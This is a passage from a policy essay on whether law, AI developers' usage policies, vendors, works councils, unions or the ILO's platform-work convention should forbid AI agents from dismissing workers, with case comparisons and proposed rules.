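Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, gives the latest version of the Oxford group's proposal. It has eight policy options, two of which are prohibitions. One covers monitoring and the other covers dismissal:

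| Subject | What the employer may not do |
|---|---|
| Where and when it monitors | Monitor workers outside work, including on breaks; in private spaces such as bathrooms; or in private conversations, especially with their representatives |
| Why it monitors or uses data | Manipulate workers emotionally or psychologically; predict whether they will use their legal rights, or persuade them not to; pursue other harmful purposes specific to the context |
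| Dismissal | End the employment relationship without meaningful human involvement, "in all circumstances" |

The second row applies even to anonymous data. Adams-Prassl and colleagues cite Whole Foods, which used software to score hundreds of its stores on their risk of union activity. If a company closed a store because of such a score, the GDPR might not apply, since the score need not contain personal data.

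The ban on automated dismissal covers only termination, for three reasons: dismissal does unusual harm, the law already has to identify when a dismissal happens in order to calculate things like notice, and the exceptions to Article 22 leave it unclear whether an employer may automate one. The group expects that rubber-stamping would become normal if the law required human involvement in a large share of decisions. For other decisions, workers would have a right to a written explanation, a discussion with a competent person, a review and the correction of mistakes.

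The wording has a gap. It refers to the employment relationship, so it might not protect a driver who works as a contractor.

In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Adams-Prassl argues that a single rule cannot suit fields as different as healthcare and consumer finance. He prefers targeted bans to broader ones, such as a ban on automating the end of an employment contract. *The Right to a Human Decision*, an abstract from September 2026, goes further and concludes that the general right in Article 22 has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity.

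These positions are compatible, because a rule can fail across millions of varied decisions and still work for a few serious ones. But supporters of a ban on automated dismissal then have to explain why a person would make that decision better. Their best answer is that most employers dismiss few enough people to look into each case properly.

### The case against

Human managers are inconsistent as well as biased. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about this problem, which they call noise. Harvard Law School's *Noise* defines it as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's performance. The rest depends on how generous the rater usually is, the rater's mood that day and how the rater responds to that employee.

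Suppose one supervisor scores an average worker's performance at 80 and another scores the same work at 70. If workers need at least 75 to keep their jobs, hers depends on which supervisor she has. A formula would give her the same score on either team. The book warns, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that such variation can create "rampant injustice".

Sibony's figure is about ratings, not dismissals, and two raters who see different parts of a job may disagree without either being wrong. Software can also take in noise from its data. A fifth of Dana's score comes from customer ratings, which depend on customers' moods. Sunstein's claim in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise is true of a fixed formula, but an LLM agent can give different answers to the same question.

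Some of the best evidence that software can outperform people comes from American courts. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm. According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), by using the algorithm the strictest judges could have jailed the same number of defendants and reduced crime by 75.8% more, or achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. But a bail algorithm predicts a fairly clear outcome, such as whether a released defendant commits a crime, while good work is harder to define in many jobs.

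Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the most thorough argument against requiring a person to decide. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none of them justifies a general one:

| Possible ground | Huq's main doubt |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Software often makes fewer mistakes, and people who override it can add new ones |
| A chance to take part and give reasons | A rushed official can be more humiliating than a machine, and the people who appeal may not be the ones with the best cases |
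| Reasoned, individual treatment | Designers build reasons into software in advance, and people rely on generalisations too |
| Wider effects, such as concentrated power | Individual rights do little to change who holds power |

One of Huq's examples is American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines, a simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from software that uses sound data and respects privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, similarly advise public officials to ask in each case whether people or software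 would do the job better.

Huq limits his argument in ways that matter for dismissal. He writes about governments, which usually apply rules made by a legislature, whereas private employers write their own. He also thinks that employers should abandon machine evaluation where job performance has no good measure, and that nobody should use machines for morally charged judgments. Many dismissals depend on partly moral questions, such as whether a flood excuses a slow week, so by Huq's own test software is poorly suited to deciding them.

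A more practical objection is that a ban may only add a human signature to automated dismissals. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft or revise it, and the state agency would investigate any disagreement, so agreeing would be much less trouble than disagreeing. An employer could comply with a badly drafted ban by setting up the same arrangement, and nominal reviewers often defer to software.

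### Would a person make dismissals fairer?

Supporters of a ban can accept much of the evidence on noise, because a ban on automated dismissal would still allow scores. A supervisor could start with the software's consistent figures and then look for what they left out. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the inference that software must be better because people are so flawed. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

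Opponents of a ban can answer that human discretion reintroduces favouritism. Suppose software flags 100 workers from each of two ethnic groups for dismissal, and supervisors review the cases and spare 40 from the first group and 20 from the second.

| | Dismissed by software alone | Dismissed after review |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 60 |
| Second group | 100 | 80 |

Both groups do better with the review, but the second does worse than the first. Whether the review is an improvement depends on how many of the flags were right. If most were wrong, the supervisors saved up to 60 people from unjust dismissal, and abolishing the review for the sake of equality would be perverse. If most were right, the supervisors mainly did favours for the first group. The case for a ban is therefore stronger when the software makes more mistakes. Employers should audit whom their supervisors spare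 as well as whom the software flags.

An alternative to a ban is to let software decide and give workers a strong right to object. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Dismissed workers would get a hearing, but possibly only after losing their wages. Even if they kept their pay during the appeal, they would have to know that they could appeal and feel able to do so. Under a ban, the employer would have to involve a person in every case.

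### If the software made no errors

If the software recorded every fact correctly and never misapplied a rule, the argument about repeated mistakes would no longer apply. Dana could not dispute the facts, but she could still want someone to make an exception or admit that the target was too high. Whether a slow month deserves dismissal depends on what an employer should expect of people, which more data cannot settle. Anderson's objection would remain in full, since an employer with perfect information has more power over its staff.

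The objection to surveillance would also remain, and could become stronger, because making the software more accurate can mean watching people more closely. The software would have to analyse what Dana's callers said to find out why she was slow, and it might need a camera to find out why an Amazon worker's scanner stopped for 11 minutes.

Banning automated dismissal does nothing about this, because a manager could watch break-room footage and then personally decide to dismiss someone. Software could also still dismiss people based on their clock-in times if only such cameras were banned. The two problems need separate rules, which is how the Oxford group treats them.

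Much ordinary monitoring, such as timing a scanner during a shift, falls outside both prohibitions. Adams-Prassl proposes a necessity test for such monitoring. An employer could use a system only if the employment contract strictly required it, the employer needed it to meet a legal obligation, or it protected someone's vital interests. The system would also have to be proportionate, and workers' consent would not be enough to justify it. A company that wanted an alarm for every ten-minute pause would have to show why it could not run the warehouse without one.

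### Four cases

The effect of a ban would depend on its wording. The first wording below follows the Oxford proposal and extends it to contractors' accounts. The second resembles the human-decision rule in the EU's Platform Work Directive. The third forbids dismissal for a particular reason, whoever makes the decision.

| Case | Only a person may end a job or close an account | Only a person may suspend or dismiss | Nobody may dismiss because of a predicted score |
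|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger reports a driver for assault | Software may suspend the driver at once | A person must decide before any suspension | No effect |
| A driver's licence lapses | Software may block work until renewal | A person must approve the block | No effect |
| A worker is often late, under a published rule | Software may count and warn, but not dismiss | The same | No effect |
| Software predicts poor performance | A person may still dismiss | The same | Dismissal forbidden |

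For the reported assault, the first wording works best because it allows an immediate suspension. But it needs a time limit, or an app could suspend a driver indefinitely without formally closing the account. The law could allow two days, with pay, before a person had to decide whether to continue the suspension. At $100 a day, that would cost the app $200 per report, which is little compared with the risk of sending an attacker another passenger. The pay and the time limit would also protect a driver whose passenger had lied. The Oxford proposal's exception for vital interests could cover the system that makes these suspensions.

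A driver whose licence has lapsed may not legally work, so a human reviewer would have little to add. Huq's argument is persuasive here because when a rule fixes which facts matter, other reasons cannot change the result.

The records may still be wrong. Adams-Prassl describes background checks that wrongly match job applicants to other people's criminal records. The software should therefore tell the driver which document is missing and restore access as soon as she provides it. It should not close her account, since she might renew the licence the next day.

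Chronic lateness is the best case for automation. Under a rule such as "three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days", workers know what to expect, and the software applies it equally to the manager's friends. But someone has to decide what "unexcused" means when a worker has a sick child, or a disability that the employer must accommodate. If a person has already judged each late arrival, the final decision takes a few minutes, so the ban adds little work. If nobody has, the worker needs a hearing before losing the job.

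Either of the first two wordings would provide that hearing, but both would probably let software issue the earlier warnings. A manager who sees three warnings on file may treat the case as settled. The right to contest decisions, as proposed by the Oxford group, would let the worker challenge each warning when it arrived. Requiring written reasons for either outcome would also limit favouritism.

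Requiring a human decision does not solve the problem of dismissing workers for a low predicted score, because a manager cannot check whether a worker will miss a target next quarter, and the worker has not yet done anything to explain. Suppose the software gives each of 100 workers a 30% chance of meeting the target, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated. If the company dismisses all of them, it loses about 30 people who would have met it.

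Such a score may also depend on how similar people have performed. A worker then has less reason to try harder, since she could lose her job whatever she does. Huq makes a related point about deterrence, but he does not think it rules out statistical predictions in general.

A ban on all predictions would be too broad, because managers also make predictions when they let a trainee go at the end of probation or choose whom to keep in a layoff. The law could instead forbid employers from dismissing anyone because of a predicted score, while letting managers judge the work the person has done. California's SB 947 has no such rule.

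A single red line could cover all four cases by combining parts of these wordings:

- Only a person who has heard the worker's side may end a job or close an account.
- Software may suspend someone only because of an urgent danger or a missing legal permit. In cases of danger, the suspension must be short and paid.
- Nobody may dismiss a worker because of a predicted score.

The first rule requires a hearing instead of "meaningful" involvement because a hearing is easier to prove. A manager can still ignore what Dana says, but an inspector can check whether the conversation took place, how long it lasted and whether the manager mentioned the flood when giving reasons.

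## Who decides which agents should not be built?

A red line on automated dismissal needs someone to set it and someone to enforce it. Legislatures can bind every employer, but they act slowly. The company that makes a model, the vendor that builds it into personnel software, or the workers it would manage can sometimes stop an agent sooner. Researchers and campaigners don't have this power, so they have to persuade someone who does.

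### AI companies

An AI company can forbid its customers to use a model for a particular purpose, and the rule applies wherever it sells the model. Three of the largest developers publish such rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). None of them bans agents from working on dismissals, but all three call for some human involvement:

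| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment decisions | No "automation of high-stakes actions" without human review | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the worker must be told about the AI | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" |
| Monitoring | No monitoring or profiling of private or sensitive information without authorisation | No tracking of people's location, online activity or communications without consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
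| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned everywhere, with the same exceptions | No specific rule |

Anthropic's rules on employment are the most detailed. They cover hiring, pay, shifts, evaluation, discipline and dismissal, and they require review by a person who has relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result. Luna, the AI shop manager at Andon Market, runs on Anthropic's models. Under the current policy, a person would have to review its hiring and pay decisions, and applicants would have to be told that AI was involved, without having to ask. Andon Labs' promise that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone adds little to these requirements.

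Anthropic's policy does not require review when a model applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and exercises no judgment about the person. If Dana's employer used Claude only to check whether her score had been below 75 for three weeks and then send the letter, the requirement would not apply. This exclusion is sensible for calculating overtime, but the best-known automated dismissals, including those at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, came from fixed rules.

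An older policy from Anthropic listed "automated determination of employment and housing decisions" among its prohibited uses. The later change to this ban may be less of a retreat than it looks, since a decision that a qualified person has properly reviewed is no longer automated.

OpenAI has broadened the wording of its rule. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* applied the rule to high-stakes "decisions". The current version applies it to "actions", which include decisions, transactions and other steps that materially affect someone, so it more clearly covers an agent that blocks a worker's login. But OpenAI does not define human review, and Google's term "supervision" could cover one person watching a screen while software dismisses hundreds of people. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

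The rules on monitoring depend heavily on consent, which means little if someone could lose their job for refusing. Anthropic's help article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells customers not to monitor people "without notification or consent", which an employer could take to mean that notice is enough, even without consent.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on emotion detection are broader than the one in the EU's AI Act. They aren't limited to biometric data, so they appear to cover an agent that looks for anger in employees' emails.

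### What a model's maker can see

All three companies look for violations. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes the use of automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic may warn a customer, limit its use or end its access. OpenAI may also end customers' access, and lets them appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

But these companies can see what customers type, not what happens in their offices. Suppose two employers tell an agent to send Dana a dismissal letter and close her account. At the first, a supervisor has spent four hours reviewing her case. At the second, a scoring program selected her and nobody reviewed the decision. Only the first use complies with OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI can't distinguish the two from the instruction alone. An AI company could ask for evidence of the review, such as the supervisor's notes, but none of the three policies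 requires customers to submit any.

The policies are also agreements with customers, so they do not give Dana a right to an appeal, compensation or her job back. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "solely responsible" for how they use the model's output. Companies can also drop these policies without a vote, just as they adopted them.

Most of this enforcement does not apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can neither see the prompts nor suspend the account. A licence can still restrict how people use a model. For example, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers modified versions of some medical models and bans using them to track people without consent, but Google would have to discover a violation before it could act. Many other open-weight models have licences that do not restrict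 their use. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under one such licence, Apache 2.0, in August 2025, so an employer could avoid OpenAI's rules on dismissal by using one of them.

### Vendors and their customers

Larger employers usually buy personnel software from a vendor. The vendor decides what its product measures and whether it can act without approval, while the employer can switch features off, overrule the results or cancel the contract. When the software treats someone unlawfully, the vendor and the employer each have a reason to blame the other.

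*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether an American vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for jobs through Workday's platform, and many of his rejections came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains Mobley's legal theory. Federal discrimination law applies to an employer and to "any agent" of the employer, here meaning a person or company acting on its behalf, not an AI agent. If employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday, it may be directly liable as their agent.

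In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. She allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying employers' criteria by rote.

Chang argues that an agent need only be subject to an employer's right to control, even if the employer rarely uses that right. This is a reply to the objection that employers do not control Workday's software because they cannot see how it ranks people. Employers keep the right to control because they can reconfigure the product, audit its results or override them. Chang would not extend liability to a company that supplies only a database with no scoring.

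This test, like Anthropic's exclusion, is less strict for simple software. If a vendor's program only multiplied Dana's call rate by a weight her employer had chosen, the vendor could argue that it took no part in the decision. That would be harder to argue if its model judged whether she was "the right fit".

The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, though many people will have sent more than one. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday is based in the state. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also kept a claim that the software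 uses signs such as gaps in work history to screen out disabled people.

Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, HR Dive notes, but neither court covers California. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the appeals court for her region before the case ends, according to a timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

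Workday calls the claims false and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. It also told reporters that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But three weeks earlier the court had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the applicants cannot check the results of at least some of those tests.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, it could extend to dismissal, because the same federal laws forbid discriminatory firing. A vendor that risked paying damages for every customer's dismissals would have a strong incentive to require human approval or leave the feature out. But the theory covers only discrimination, so it would not help someone like Dana. This route is also slow. Mobley's case is almost four years old, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

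### Works councils and unions

German workers can stop some monitoring software before their employer starts using it. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council (a body elected by the staff) needs its agreement to introduce technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied it to attendance records kept in Excel, so a works council would have a say over Dana's scoring program.

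The council cannot block a tool forever, although people often call this a veto. If the council and the employer disagree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board may approve the software with conditions, and the council could ask for one that keeps automated scores out of dismissals. Employers complain that the process also delays harmless tools, which is plausible if even a spreadsheet can require negotiation.

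An employer must also consult the council before each dismissal, and a dismissal without that consultation is void. If the council objects to an ordinary dismissal on certain grounds, such as a suitable vacancy elsewhere in the company, and the worker sues, the employer must generally keep the worker on until the case ends. Some German workers therefore have an income while they contest a dismissal, which Normandin and Lira lacked at Amazon Flex.

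A Hamburg case from January 2024 showed a limit of these rights. An employer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts, and the works council tried to stop it. The labour court refused to intervene because the employer could not see what employees typed and so could not use the tool to monitor them. By the same reasoning, a council might have no say when a manager privately asks a chatbot whom to dismiss, although the employer would still have to consult the council before dismissing anyone. Coverage is also limited, since fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, though those that do tend to be large and employ roughly two-fifths of the workforce.

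American unions have to win similar protection through bargaining. The Teamsters' national contract with the delivery company UPS bars the company from firing a driver based solely on information from GPS or a later tracking system, except for dishonesty. UPS can therefore fire a driver if GPS shows that the driver invented a delivery, but not if it shows only a long stop.

The UPS clause uses the word "solely", so the company could look for a second piece of evidence, such as a supervisor's observation. But a UPS driver can dispute the decision through a grievance procedure with the union's help, so relying on token evidence is riskier for the company than it would be against a worker acting alone. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. California's SB 947 allows a union to replace the law's protections with its own.

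### What workers want agents to do

A red line on building agents could also follow workers' preferences. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like an AI agent to take over in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the largest study of these preferences. The Stanford team recruited them through two freelance and survey platforms and LinkedIn between January and May 2025. Participants rated tasks from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely") after considering whether they enjoyed the work and feared losing their jobs.

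| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks with an average rating above 3 | 46.1% of 844 tasks |
| Tasks with an average of 4 or more | 7.1% |
| Tasks with an average of 2 or less | 6.2% |
| Occupations whose workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent | 45.2% |
| Workers who expressed fears or other negative views about using AI | 28.0% |

Workers were therefore open to automating nearly half the tasks, but felt strongly about very few. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Among those with negative views, 45% did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable, and 23% (only about 6% of all participants) feared it would replace them.

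The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what agents could already do. Their "red light" zone contains tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep. They then matched companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address. Of these matches, 41% fell either in this zone or among tasks that workers did not want automated and agents could not yet do well. Startups were evidently not choosing products by asking workers, perhaps because employers pay for the products.

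The study does not show what workers think of being managed by an agent, because people rated only tasks they do themselves. If a supervisor wanted to hand over performance reviews, the survey would count that as worker support even if the people under review hated the idea. It also covered only work done on a computer, so it left out most of what warehouse pickers and couriers do. Researchers could better inform a red line on dismissal by asking workers which decisions about themselves they would let an agent make, and on what terms.

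### How a practice gets onto a list of prohibitions

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition shows how long it can take to forbid a practice. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, did not ban emotion recognition and only required companies to tell people about it. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban with narrow exceptions. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, but in December negotiators kept the ban only for workplaces and schools. It took effect in February 2025, almost four years after the proposal.

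Automated dismissal could follow the same route. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change. It can add high-risk uses by itself, within limits, but a new prohibition needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Emotion inference was also an easier target because the science behind it was weak and few employers depended on it. Scores and rankings are much more widespread, so more companies would lobby to keep them. California's SB 947 originally included a ban on predicting workers' behaviour, but legislators removed most of the ban.

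### The ILO's platform work convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and Britain abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

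The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) regulates automated dismissal but does not ban it. Under Article 15, a worker deactivated by an automated system can ask for a written explanation and, "as appropriate", a review. Governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in this process. Article 17 forbids deactivation on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds, and Article 13 requires platforms to tell people, before they start work, about their automated systems.

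The convention's rule is much weaker than that of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a person to make the decision to close a worker's account. Under the convention, software can close a courier's account, and no person has to be involved until the courier complains.

De Stefano (2026), in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, interprets the treaty more generously. He argues that the review must be meaningful and done by a person who can hear the worker's account and reverse the decision, because software that repeats its own calculation is not reviewing anything. He also thinks that "unlawful" grounds can include arbitrary ones, even for the self-employed. De Stefano wrote a draft convention at the request of the international union confederation, so he is not a neutral reader, but his point about software reviewing itself is hard to dispute. The wording is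 vague partly because spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated Articles 15 and 17 in private. The conference also ran out of time to finish guidelines that could have clarified it.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the first two ratifications, in June 2027 at the earliest. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. Stephen Normandin, the Flex driver in Phoenix, could not rely on the convention unless the United States, which voted against it, ratified it.

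It also leaves out ordinary workplaces. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* suggests that lawmakers and courts could still use it as a benchmark there, since a warehouse worker can find an automated decision as hard to challenge as a courier does. The global union federation IndustriALL, in *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), also considers it a precedent for AI at work. As a benchmark, though, it supports a right of appeal rather than a red line.

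### Researchers and campaigners

Some researchers want to stop certain agents from being built. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks increase as people give an agent more control. They oppose building systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position and discusses lethal weapons as one example.

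This line does not fit automated dismissal well. An agent that can only read personnel files, send email and close accounts stays within predefined constraints, yet it could dismiss the entire staff. An agent that searches for new materials might write its own code without limits and never make a decision about anyone. The argument about ceding control still applies to employers. However, Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who gives up control, while an employer who hands dismissals to an agent mostly puts other people at risk.

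More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, and over 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments seem very unlikely to meet. The statement warns of mass unemployment and human rights violations, among other dangers. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that copy themselves without permission.

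None of these examples concerns dismissal. A ban on mass surveillance might cover a government that tracks its citizens but not an employer that photographs 500 home workers every three minutes. The organisers have a reasonable case for leaving out workplace issues, since countries are more likely to agree on a short list of catastrophic risks, and national labour law can deal with dismissal. Workers' groups would therefore have to campaign for this red line separately, as they did for the ILO convention.

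### Could anyone enforce a ban on building?

Luna recommended a dismissal with the same model and tools it used to order stock, so it would be hard to define which agents a ban on building should cover. A law against agents "designed to dismiss staff" would stop a vendor from advertising one, but the vendor could sell the same product as a personnel assistant. A ban on every agent capable of dismissing people would cover most general agents, including those that help a manager draw up a rota.

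Developers could train models to refuse to carry out a dismissal that no person has approved. That might stop a careless employer, but a dishonest one could tell the model that a supervisor had approved it.

It would be more practical to regulate how much an agent can do without permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision", separate from how capable the agent is. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. Just below full autonomy, the user is an approver, whom the agent must ask before taking certain steps.

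Lawmakers could require this stop in payroll and personnel systems. The software would block a dismissal until a named manager had logged in and recorded when they heard the worker's side and why they decided on dismissal. This would work even with open-weight models, because an agent on the employer's own computer still needs the payroll system to close someone's record. A manager could give the agent their password, but any false entry it made would be evidence against the employer, and Dana could testify that nobody had called her.

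A ban on building such agents would be easiest to enforce against large platforms. Uber built the systems that suspended its drivers, so the Dutch regulator did not have to trace a chain of developers and vendors. The ban would be hardest to enforce against a café owner who asks a chatbot about a waiter and then dismisses him by text message. The owner may have no personnel system to regulate, and the chatbot is a general-purpose tool also used for tasks such as writing the menu. A law entitling the waiter to a hearing before dismissal could protect him where a ban on building could not.
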